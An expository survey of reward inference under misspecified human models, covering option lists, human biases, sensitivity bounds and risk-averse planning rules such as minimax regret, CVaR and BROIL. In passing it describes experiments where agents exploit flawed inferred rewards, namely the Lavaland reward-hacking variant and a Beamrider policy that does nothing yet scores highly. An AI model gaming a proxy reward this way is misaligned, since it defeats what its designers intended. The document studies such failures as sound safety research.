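The figures come from simulations in four gridworlds of 20 by 20 squares, with a goal in one corner and varying amounts of lava. The robot knew the reward for reaching the goal, but had to learn the person's rewards for touching lava and for each extra step. The simulated person gave the best demonstration on their own list. The robot then computed one posterior with the correct list and another with the wrong list, and planned with the mean reward function of each. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong list. It can be negative because the wrong list sometimes gives a reward estimate closer to the true one.

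The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The high mean in class B3 comes from a few disasters. The worst of its 24 runs had a regret of 24.7, which is half the class's total. The largest regrets in A3 and B2 were 1.2 and 1.6. B3's mean is only about 1.6 standard errors above zero, so the simulations are better evidence that disasters can happen than of how often they do.

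The delivery robot shows how such a disaster happens. Its owner wants to spare the plants, but the gate on the path round the lawn is locked. The owner can choose between two equally long routes, one across a single strip of lawn and the other across two, and takes the first. If the extra strip makes the second route 2.2 points worse for an owner who cares about plants, that owner would take the first route 90% of the time. An owner who cares only about speed would take it half the time. The choice should therefore raise the robot's belief in $R_2$, the candidate that values plants, from 50% to 64%. But the robot doesn't know about the locked gate. It thinks the owner could have gone round the lawn and chose to cross it, so its belief in $R_2$ falls to 10%.

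The robot learned the opposite of the truth because the owner's choice was the worst option on the robot's list. This can't happen if the list contains everything the person considered, since it then includes at least one option the person rejected as worse, or if the person was able to choose the best option. Neither condition holds in class B3. In one of the gridworld examples, the person had two bad paths to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. That path was the longest on the robot's list and had the most lava, so the robot concluded that the person liked long paths and lava.

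Other errors cancel out on average. If the best option is on both lists, a person who chooses perfectly will pick it from either one. Swapping the lists then swaps the correct and mistaken posteriors, so the regret changes sign. If each pair of lists is as likely as the swapped pair, the average regret is zero. This is why the results for A1 and A2 mirror each other. The cancellation helps little in practice, because real errors are lopsided. For example, a robot that doesn't know some gates are locked is not equally likely to think that open gates are locked.

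Freedman and colleagues report that leaving out real options tended to make the robot overconfident, and adding imaginary ones tended to make it underconfident. The reverse seems true in the peanuts example, where the imaginary option raised the robot's belief from 50% to 90%. A robot that assumes people choose nearly perfectly keeps only the candidate reward functions under which the chosen option beats every other option on the list, so each extra option can only rule out more candidates. A swapped sign in the paper's calculation would explain the mismatch.

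The researchers also tested a more natural bias in a fifth gridworld. The person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the route, so they considered only paths that finished there, all of which crossed lava. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, which led to a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a long list of options, because this makes class B3 less likely. This seems sensible as protection against the worst case. The evidence that a long list actively helps is weak, since a mean regret of −0.04 could easily be due to chance, and an overly long list misled the robot in the shop.

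### When people plan badly

A robot can know a person's options and still misjudge how they choose. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known biases by changing parts of the Bellman equation. Lowering the discount factor makes a person short-sighted. Sharpening the transition probabilities gives them an illusion of control, so they treat a risky path as nearly certain to work. Other changes make them optimistic, averse to losses, or interested only in the most intense moment of an experience.

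The main test used 20 random problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. The robot was scored by its log loss, $-\log P(R\mid D)$, where $R$ is the true reward function and $D$ is the evidence. A robot that assumed Boltzmann-rational choices did much worse with biased people than one that knew the bias. Sometimes it did worse than a robot that ignored the evidence and kept its prior. For example, a person who plans only four steps ahead may walk to a small reward because the larger one is more than four steps away. A robot that assumes the Boltzmann model takes this as evidence that the larger reward isn't worth much more.

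When the robot knew the bias, some biased people taught it more than perfectly rational ones did. This happened at some strength of every type of bias but one. In a driving simulation where a car had to merge into a lane, the robot tried to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the robot's log loss was 1.383, close to the 1.386 it would have had with no evidence. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would overtake off the road if they cared enough about speed and merge otherwise, which reduced the loss to 0.690.

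A choice is informative about the reward only if it varies with the reward. Boltzmann mistakes vary with it, so they can reveal the scale of the rewards when perfect choices can't. Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly.

The robot needs an accurate model of the bias to gain this extra information. However, it often did better than with the Boltzmann model when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, also did less harm than assuming Boltzmann-rational choices. But each simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people combine several.

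### How accurate does the human model have to be?

No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about a learner that picks the reward parameters $\theta$ under which the observed actions are most probable.

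The discouraging result applies to any problem with continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever. For any human model and any set of observed actions, there is a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but whose true reward parameters differ from the ones the learner infers by a squared error more than half the largest possible.

The proof constructs this person to fit the data. Suppose actions run from 0 to 1, and the person's reward is highest near 0. They behave as the model predicts, except that they are strangely drawn to a tiny interval next to 1. The probability density there can be a billion times higher than elsewhere, but if the interval is only a trillionth wide, they will choose from it about once in a thousand times. Their behaviour is therefore almost indistinguishable from the model's predictions. But if the one action the learner sees comes from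 that interval, it infers that the person's reward is highest near 1. Hong and colleagues consider this contrived, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions the learner observes.

The encouraging result needs two assumptions. One is that a single $\theta$ fits the person's behaviour best. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$ everywhere. Write $\pi_H$ for the person's actual behaviour, $\pi_M$ for the model's prediction given the true parameters $\theta^*$, and $\hat\theta$ for the learner's estimate. Then

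$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_H(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_M(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

where the average on the right is over the states that the person visits.

With unlimited data, the bound has a short proof. The learner minimises the average of $-\log\pi_M$ over the person's actions. This function curves upwards at a rate of at least $c$, so its value at $\theta^*$ exceeds its minimum, at $\hat\theta$, by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$. Its value at $\theta^*$ also exceeds the lowest value that any model could reach by exactly the KL divergence. The minimum can't be below that lowest value, so $\tfrac{c}{2}\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$ is at most the KL divergence. (This argument needs log-concavity only for the learner's model, while Hong and colleagues assume it for the person too.) Under these conditions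 the posterior also settles around $\hat\theta$, so the bound applies to the mean reward function.

The bound is linear in the squared error, so halving the error itself requires a model four times as close. Log-concavity also fails in some ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three gridworld where moving up is best when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Under log-concavity, an action that becomes less attractive as $\theta$ rises can't become more attractive again as $\theta$ keeps rising.

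They also bound the divergence for particular biases, but the bounds are very loose. In their larger gridworlds, with five actions, a discount factor of 0.98 and a goal worth 3 points, the upper bound on the divergence is 750 when the person's beliefs about the transition probabilities have a total error of 0.01. The case for optimism therefore depends on the experiments.

In three gridworlds, the person either underestimated the chance of slipping or undervalued later rewards. In the video game Lunar Lander, the simulated pilot misjudged the engines or was still learning to fly. The error in the inferred reward was small when the learner's model of the human was close to the actual behaviour, and grew steadily as the two diverged. The researchers then collected flights from ten people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity. They trained a program to imitate these people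 and treated it as the true human behaviour. The learner's estimate of the landing pad's position improved as they moved its model from near-perfect flying towards this imitation.

These experiments are reassuring about errors that shrink evenly, but they don't test a model that is accurate nearly everywhere and badly wrong about one kind of choice. In each experiment, the learner also had to infer only a single number, such as the position of the pad, so the same behaviour was unlikely to have two explanations.

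### Which errors can the learner tolerate?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors in the human model still let a learner with unlimited data infer a good enough reward function. Under one standard, the inferred reward function is good enough if it has the same best policies as the true one. Under a second, it must rank all policies in the same order as the true one.

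A learner that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error in that assumption, whether it needs to find the best policies or rank all policies correctly. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choices finds the right best policies as long as the person takes the best actions more often than the others. The person can make many random mistakes and still meet this condition, but short-sightedness can break it by making a bad action the most frequent one. The learner gets the whole ranking right only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, though it can be wrong about the rationality parameter.

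The easier standard isn't enough for the expected-reward rule, which also depends on how much better one option is than another. Suppose an owner picks the better of two routes 60% of the time, whether that route saves a few seconds or spares a flower bed. A robot that uses the Boltzmann formula with $\beta=1$ will identify the better route every time, but it will infer a reward difference of 0.4 points in every case. It can't weigh a small chance of ruining the flowers against a large chance of saving a few seconds, because it assigns the same value to both.

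Errors about discounting are worse. In theory, the learner may fail both standards if it is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor or about how actions lead to new states. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how wrong the learned reward can be, using a distance that is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For any error in the discount factor, this distance reaches about 0.5 in some cases.

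Potential shaping explains why. Adding $\gamma_1\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to each step's reward doesn't affect the behaviour of someone whose discount factor is $\gamma_1$. For an agent with a different discount factor $\gamma_2$, the terms no longer cancel, and the total reward changes by

$$-\Phi(s_0)+(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma_2^{\,t}\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

With $\gamma_1=0.9$, $\gamma_2=0.91$ and a state where $\Phi$ is 1,000, each visit to that state now incurs a 10-point penalty before discounting. We can make this penalty as large as we like by increasing $\Phi$, without changing the first person's behaviour.

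This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who found that the damage from a wrong discount factor is at most proportional to the error, but the two results rest on different assumptions. If shaping can change $\theta$ without changing behaviour, the probabilities do not change in that direction, $c$ is zero, and Hong and colleagues' bound no longer applies. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have many reward functions that fit equally well. But their results describe the worst case over all reward functions, including those with very large shaping terms, which a reasonable prior would make improbable. They acknowledge that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of the negative results, as long as the set still contains the true one.

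The 2024 paper also proves that, under any human model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, small changes in behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. For example, someone who barely prefers one route behaves almost like someone who barely prefers the other. The distance measure counts these two people as complete opposites because it ignores scale. The result is less worrying for the expected-reward rule if the agent keeps track of scale, because such an agent would see that little is at stake between the routes.

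*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) describes a milder error, in which the expert follows a reward function close to the true one. According to the paper, the reward function learned from such an expert does about as well in new environments as the expert would. This guarantee assumes that the expert is Boltzmann-like in every environment, so it doesn't cover the shopper or the short-sighted driver.

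### Why more data doesn't cure the error

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans argue that a learner can be wrong about a person's actions, information or long-term plans, and that collecting more of the same data won't correct the mistake. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk.

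In their main simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. A rational person would do it on the first day or never. Alice cares about it but puts it off until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumed rational choices with some noise was very confident that she didn't care about the task. When she finally did it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, where people give too much weight to the immediate future, never became confident that she didn't care.

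In this case the last day's data undid the mistake, but a learner that sees only short extracts from many people's lives might never see that day. Rohin Shah, who reposted the essay, notes that this problem would disappear if the learner knew how each person would act in every situation.

Long plans can also lead the agent to learn the wrong reward. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that infers they enjoy boring work will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A learner that infers the goal can make better predictions, but only if the rest of its model is accurate.

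We can put numbers on this. Say the first model gives a 99% probability to each day of work and 1% to what happens on day 100. The second model knows about the goal and gives 90% to every day, because it slightly underestimates how persistent the person is. The odds in favour of the false explanation are then

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.90}\right)^{99}\times\frac{0.01}{0.90}\approx 139$$

to one. After a second period of 100 days, they are about 19,000 to one. As in Berk's result, the posterior moves towards whatever predicts best. If a shortcut to the goal then appears, a robot that believes the first model will assume the person wants to go on with the boring work.

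Even perfect predictions of a person's behaviour wouldn't always reveal what the person values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in a huge range of imaginary situations. People distinguish between valuing something and being addicted to it because they know what addiction is like. A learner that sees only what Bob does, or would do, can't make that distinction. One proposal is to give more weight to choices people make after careful reflection, but this is hard to turn into a workable algorithm.

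### Can the agent learn the link from labelled examples?

If behaviour alone can't reveal both the reward and the human model, researchers can supply examples with known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on many such tasks. For each task, the network receives a state and recordings of someone's behaviour, and predicts the reward of that state. The method doesn't assume that people are rational, or even that they are trying to perform the task.

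Training minimises the squared error, which gives this method a direct connection to the expected-reward rule. For a given state and given behaviour $x$, the average squared error of a prediction $g$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g-R)^2\mid x\big]=\big(g-\mathbb{E}[R\mid x]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $g$, so the best prediction is the posterior mean. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the method converges to the mean reward function, and the policy that optimises this function has the highest expected reward. The mix of tasks in the training data acts as the prior. If it included many shoppers who overlook dull packaging, the network would learn that buying the flashy packet is weak evidence of what a shopper likes.

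They tested the method on a simulated robot arm. In one experiment, the demonstrator only reached towards where an object should go and never picked it up. The arm trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for an arm trained on the true rewards. Imitation methods made no progress, as expected when the demonstrator doesn't perform the task. Consistently wrong demonstrations did less harm than noisy ones, because the network could learn to reverse a consistent error.

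The method needs a lot of labelled data for difficult tasks. The table shows the average fraction of the distance covered when the demonstrator circled the wrong spot.

| Training data | Reaching a point | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
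| True rewards | 0.96 | 0.90 |

When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the arm might go, the network sometimes gave high rewards to the wrong places, and the arm went there. An agent that optimises the inferred reward will look for such places, so the labels have to cover states that no demonstrator would visit.

All the demonstrators were programs, and the simulator supplied their true rewards. Researchers have to determine real people's rewards another way. If they infer those rewards using a wrong theory of human bias, the inferred rewards will contain the same mistake, which is why Chan and colleagues chose to simulate people. Researchers can instead assign goals to people, as Ghosal and colleagues did, provided people pursue assigned goals the same way they pursue their own.

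The guarantee also requires that people behave the same way in training and in use. If a shopper starts reading labels, the link between their purchases and their tastes changes, but the network keeps using the old link. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling human error also assumes that people's behaviour stays fixed. The paper instead studies people who are still learning.

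The network returns only the mean, so it would give the delivery robot no reason to phone its owner. Another network could be trained on the same data to predict the spread of the rewards or several possible reward functions. Neither prediction would help with Bob unless somebody first decided whether to label his cigarettes as something he values.

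## Do rules that penalise uncertainty do better?

Two agents that follow the expected-reward rule behave alike if their posteriors have the same mean, however much their candidate reward functions disagree. A risk-averse rule marks an action down when its reward varies across plausible candidates. If the posterior is right, no such rule can earn more on average than the expected-reward rule. A risk-averse rule may still be worth using because it may avoid the worst mistakes while losing only a little reward on average, and because the posterior may be wrong.

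### Four rules and four routes

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a smaller garden with four routes past it. The faster routes do more damage to the plants. The robot gives probability 0.9 to $R_1$ (speed) and 0.1 to $R_2$ (speed and plants).

| Route | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Expected reward | Worst case | Largest regret | Average over the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the flower beds | 10 | −10 | 8 | −10 | 12 | 0 |
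| Across the lawn | 6 | −2 | 5.2 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Along the hedge | 5 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Round the outside | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

The expected-reward rule sends the robot through the flower beds. The worst-case rule, also called maximin, looks only at the candidate that rates an action lowest:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\min_i R_i(a)$$

It sends the robot round the outside. Minimax regret instead measures how far each action falls short of the best action under each candidate, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest:

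$$a^*=\arg\min_a\max_i\Big[\max_{a'}R_i(a')-R_i(a)\Big]$$

The lawn route wins because it is 4 points worse than the flower beds under $R_1$ and 4 points worse than the outside route under $R_2$.

Conditional value at risk averages over the worst share $q$ of the posterior. If $X$ is the reward of an action, which varies with the candidate, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q[X]=\max_\sigma\Big(\sigma-\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\sigma-X,0)\big]\Big)$$

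where $\sigma$ acts as the cut-off for the bad cases. With $q=0.2$, the worst fifth of the posterior consists of the 10% on $R_2$ and another 10% from $R_1$, so the hedge route scores $(1+5)/2=3$ and wins. With $q=1$ the formula gives the expected reward, and with $q$ at 0.1 or below it gives the worst case. All of these rules need the candidates to share a common scale, as the expected-reward rule does.

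If the robot's probabilities are right, the hedge route earns 3.4 points less on average than the flower beds. It earns more if the true probability of $R_2$ is above about 31%. Conditional value at risk therefore works like insurance against an overconfident posterior.

The worst-case rule and minimax regret don't use the probabilities, so somebody has to decide which candidates are plausible enough to count. Minimax regret also depends on options that the robot rejects. If someone closes the route through the flower beds, the largest regret of the hedge route falls to 1, and the robot switches from the lawn to the hedge route.

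### Caution and questions

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies minimax regret to whole policies. The agent knows only an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. If its policy has a maximum regret of $\delta$, no other policy can beat it by more than $\delta$ under any reward function within the bounds. The agent narrows the bounds by asking whether a particular reward is at least some number. To choose which reward to ask about, it weights the gap between each reward's bounds by how often its own policy, or the rival policy that would cause it the most regret, reaches that state and takes that action. It then picks the reward with the largest weighted gap.

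In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the agent found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average, and could prove its policy optimal after fewer than 100. It still had 68% of its original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the bounds, because most of the rewards didn't affect the decision. In a problem about sharing computing resources between servers, it asked questions about 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action, while an agent using the worst-case rule asked questions about 68% and did worse. The simulated users never gave a wrong answer. Exact calculation was feasible only for small problems, although a faster approximation was usually close.

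The original garden example shows why the worst-case rule gives a robot little reason to ask. If phoning the owner takes 1 point off the reward, a robot that phones earns 9 by the shortcut under $R_1$ and 5 by the detour under $R_2$. Without a call, the detour earns 6 under both. Phoning therefore lowers the worst-case reward from 6 to 5, so a robot using the worst-case rule doesn't phone. A robot using minimax regret does phone, because the call reduces its largest regret from 4 to 1.

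### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined worst-case planning with a posterior inferred from a hand-written reward function. Their engineer, Alice, writes a proxy reward by giving a weight to each feature of the terrain. The robot assumes that she chose the proxy weights $\tilde w$ for the behaviour they produce in her training environment $\tilde M$:

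$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^*\cdot\phi(\xi)\mid \xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

Here $w^*$ is the list of true weights, $\pi$ gives the probability that a robot with Alice's proxy follows the trajectory $\xi$, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists the trajectory's features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. The rationality parameter $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards.

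Without lava in training, the lava entry in $\phi(\xi)$ is always zero, so the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior if the prior treats the weights as independent. Similarly, if two sensors always agree in training, only the sum of their weights affects the formula, so the robot can't learn which sensor matters.

To normalise the likelihood exactly, the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every proxy that Alice might have written. One approximation uses only a random sample of proxies. Another treats the behaviour that the proxy produces in training as if Alice had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

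They tested both in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often the robot entered lava in four versions:

- In the side-effects version, the robot had a feature for lava, but Alice had never had a reason to set its weight.
- In the reward-hacking version, the robot had two sensors that agreed in training. In testing, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
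- In the raw-observation version, the robot saw 50 numbers for each square and had no feature for lava. Alice's proxy was a linear function fitted to examples of dirt, grass and target squares.
- In the classifier version, a program first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy scored the labels.

The robot sampled reward functions from its posterior and planned for the worst of them. In the first three versions, it entered lava much less often than a robot that treated the proxy as the true reward. Both robots did worse in the classifier version. On most maps, the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target. The inference was also harder because the labels are not a linear function of the raw observations.

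This is good evidence against taking a written reward literally. It is weaker evidence for penalising uncertainty, because the main experiment didn't include a robot that used the same posterior with the expected-reward rule. In the side-effects version, such a robot would value lava at the prior mean, so with a prior centred on zero, it needs some penalty to keep it out of the lava.

### Worst compared with what?

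Adding a constant to every reward under one candidate doesn't change what that candidate recommends, and usually no evidence could reveal the constant. It can still change the worst-case choice. Here is the original garden, with 100 points added to every reward under $R_2$:

| | Shortcut | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ (probability 0.9) | 10 | 6 | |
| $R_2$ (probability 0.1) | −50 | 6 | |
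| $R_2$ plus 100 | 50 | 106 | |
| Worst case before | −50 | 6 | Detour |
| Worst case after | 10 | 6 | Shortcut |
| Expected reward before | 4 | 6 | Detour |
| Expected reward after | 14 | 16 | Detour |

After the change, both routes get their lowest score from $R_1$, so the worst-case rule depends only on $R_1$ and the robot drives through the flowers. The choice under conditional value at risk over the worst 20% changes in the same way. The choice under minimax regret doesn't change, because the rule subtracts the best reward under each candidate reward function, so any constant added to a candidate cancels.

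Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a reference point, and measure each trajectory against something that has the same value under every candidate. The choice of reference can change which action the robot takes, because it takes the reference option unless another option scores higher under every candidate. If we set the detour to 0 under both candidates, the shortcut scores 4 and −56, and the robot takes the detour. If we set the shortcut to 0, the detour scores −4 and 56, and the robot takes the shortcut.

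They compared three reference points: the starting state, the average features of the proxy's behaviour in training, and a measure of the total reward available under each candidate. The training behaviour worked best, which they attribute to the training and test maps being similar. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

They also had to decide when to apply the minimum. The robot can find the worst reward function for a whole trajectory, or find the worst one separately at each step:

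$$\max_\xi\min_i w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_\xi\sum_t\min_i w_i\cdot\phi(s_t)$$

The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, since a different reward function can be the worst at each step, but it was substantially more reliable in the experiments. This is probably because the robot had only a limited sample of reward functions, and the whole-trajectory version works only if a single function in that sample gives suitably low rewards to every kind of terrain.

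### Going back to the designer

A robot that doesn't know whether lava is bad could also ask its designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the designer choose repeatedly from small sets of reward functions. In the paper's example, Alice would pay \$5 to avoid a stopover and \$3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts her reward function until her agent buys the \$7 non-stop day flight she wants, and never notices that she forgot about overnight flights. From her final reward function, the agent can tell only that this flight is the best one. To learn more, it offers her two reward functions that ignore stopovers. With one it would buy a \$6 overnight flight, and with the other an \$8 day flight, so her choice shows how she feels about overnight flights.

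After as few as five questions to simulated designers, small sets chosen at random led to lower regret in new environments than the original method. Choosing the most informative sets did better still. These agents planned with the mean reward function, so the improvement came from better evidence, not caution. But the method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, so the designer's answers would still not reveal that lava is bad.

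*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) moves the questions to batches of environments that the agent meets in use. Until it has the answers, the agent plans cautiously, using either the worst sampled reward in each state or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Liampas reports that this method was more accurate and efficient than the earlier ones and adapted quickly to unfamiliar features.

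### Trading the average against the tail

Brown and colleagues wanted something between the expected-reward rule and the worst-case rule. Their method, BROIL (the initials of their paper's title), looks for the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(R)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q[V^\pi(R)]$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is the expected-reward rule, and with $\lambda=0$ only the worst share of the posterior counts.

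For a problem with known dynamics and a finite sample of reward functions, a linear program finds the best policy. Its main variables are $u(s,a)$, the discounted number of times the agent expects to take action $a$ in state $s$. They must be non-negative and satisfy one equation for each state:

$$\sum_a u(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}T(s',a',s)\,u(s',a')$$

Every visit to a state must be either a start there, which has probability $p_0(s)$, or a transition into it. The return under each sampled reward function is linear in $u$, as in the proof about the mean reward function. The cut-off $\sigma$ is also a variable, and an extra variable for each sampled reward function replaces the maximum in the formula for conditional value at risk. Dividing $u(s,a)$ by the sum of $u$ over all actions in $s$ gives the probability of choosing $a$ in $s$. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands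 of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

One test was about when to replace parts in ageing factory machines. Replacing parts is expensive. Leaving them alone costs little on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, especially for old machines. The policy for $\lambda=1$ never replaced anything. With $\lambda=0$ and the tail set to the worst 1% of 2,000 sampled reward functions, the policy always replaced parts in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ greatly improved reward in the tail for a small loss in average reward.

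BROIL penalises uncertainty about the reward function but averages over random outcomes, including randomness the agent introduces itself. If the lunch robot tosses a coin between curry and sushi, its policy is worth 5 on average under both candidate reward functions, so BROIL treats the coin toss as perfectly safe. The person still has an even chance of getting a lunch they hate.

In another test, a demonstrator avoided red squares on part of a grid, which left the penalty for red uncertain elsewhere. The expected-reward policy took a shortcut through red. Brown and colleagues also tried two versions of the cautious policy with $\lambda=0$. The version that measured absolute reward still crossed one red square, because white squares also carried a high penalty in its bad cases, which made a long route look risky. The version that measured reward relative to the demonstrator avoided red completely.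 The two versions differ only in what they compare the reward with, so this is the reference-point problem again.

Both versions did better than two earlier methods, but Brown and colleagues scored every policy against the posterior rather than a true reward function. BROIL directly maximises that kind of score, so the result shows that the optimisation works but not that a person would prefer the outcome.

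### Tests against a true objective

The linear program needs a list of states and known dynamics, and neither is available for video games or robot arms. In such settings, researchers can get a posterior with Bayesian REX, which learns from ranked demonstrations. It first trains a neural network to turn pixels into a short list of features. It then samples weights for those features by a random walk, favouring weights that give higher-ranked demonstrations better scores. Scoring a demonstration only requires multiplying its features by the weights and adding the results, with no planning, so the method can draw hundreds of thousands of samples.

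In an experiment with the Atari game Beamrider, the lower tail of the posterior exposed a flaw in the inferred reward that the mean did not. The inferred reward functions strongly favoured staying alive, so the researchers tested a policy that does nothing. This policy can survive for tens of thousands of frames, because after the player is hit, the game sends no more enemies until the player moves. It can never score a point, yet its mean reward under the posterior was high. The fifth percentile of its reward, however, was deeply negative. When the researchers added the do-nothing run as a badly ranked demonstration and sampled again, the flaw disappeared.

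Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, turned BROIL into a training method for such problems. At each step, the program runs the current policy, scores the runs under every sampled reward function and finds the cut-off $\sigma$. It then adjusts the policy, in effect applying the expected-reward rule to a posterior that gives extra weight to the reward functions on which the policy currently does badly. With $\lambda=0.8$ and the worst 5% as the tail, the reward functions in the tail get 24% of the total weight instead of 5%.

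Two of the experiments compare this method with policies that optimise a single reward function, either the best-fitting one or the mean under the posterior from Bayesian REX. In one, a robot learned to pick up rubbish while keeping off a grey border. In the other, a robot arm had to reach a target, sometimes with a region of unknown value in the way.

| Policy optimises | Rubbish collected | Steps on grey border | Arm: steps in unknown region | Arm: steps at target |
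|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean reward function | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| BROIL objective | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

In the rubbish task, the demonstrations didn't show whether people valued the rubbish or just the white floor where it lay. The mean reward function gave the two about equal weight, so the robot could get a high reward by staying on the white floor. Under many other candidate reward functions, the white floor had a negative weight, and the robot had to pick up rubbish to get any reward. The BROIL policy had to do reasonably well under those functions too. In the game Boxing, BROIL beat its opponent by about 24 points on average, while the scores of the other methods ranged from −15 to 1.7.

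These are the most direct comparisons of the mean with a penalty, and the penalty did better. However, for the rubbish and Boxing tasks, Javed and colleagues report the best value of $\lambda$ they tried, and a user who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose it that way. In the arm task, the difference in steps at the target is small compared with the spread between runs. The difference is clearer in the unknown region, where the demonstrations gave no information and the inferred weights ranged from −1 to 1, but counting steps there as a fault assumes that the region is bad. Lavaland makes the same assumption, since its only unfamiliar terrain is lava.

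The method also became unstable when $\lambda$ was close to zero. In a navigation task, the policy trained with $\lambda=0$ did worse than the one trained with $\lambda=0.2$ on both average reward and the tail.

### What caution gives up

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid "a giant pot of gold". Penalising variance can be even more perverse, because it can make a robot reject a route that is never worse than the alternative. Suppose one route is worth 2 under both of the delivery robot's candidates, and another is worth 2 under $R_1$ and 20 under $R_2$. The second route has a higher mean, 3.8, but its variance is 29.2. A robot that subtracts a tenth of the variance from the mean therefore scores it at 0.9 and takes the first route. Worst-case planning and conditional value at risk avoid this problem because they never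 penalise an action for turning out better than expected.

Rules that penalise uncertainty can still lead to paralysis. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Similarly, if reward is measured relative to staying at home, a robot that maximises worst-case reward makes a trip only if every candidate reward function rates the trip better than staying. Suppose each candidate has an independent 1% chance of rating a useful trip worse. With 10 candidates the robot makes the trip 90% of the time, with 100 candidates 37% of the time, and with 1,000 almost never. Adding candidates is the usual protection against leaving out the true reward function, but here it makes paralysis more likely.

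A penalty also doesn't help when none of the candidate reward functions reflects the danger. For Carey's robot with the sign error, the risky plan scores highest under every candidate, so a worst-case rule still chooses it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar point about Lavaland: if the robot saw terrain only as colour values, probably no linear reward function would come close to the true one, and inferring a posterior over such functions wouldn't help. Risk-averse rules also rely on the tail of the posterior, which a small sample or a simple approximation is most likely to get wrong.

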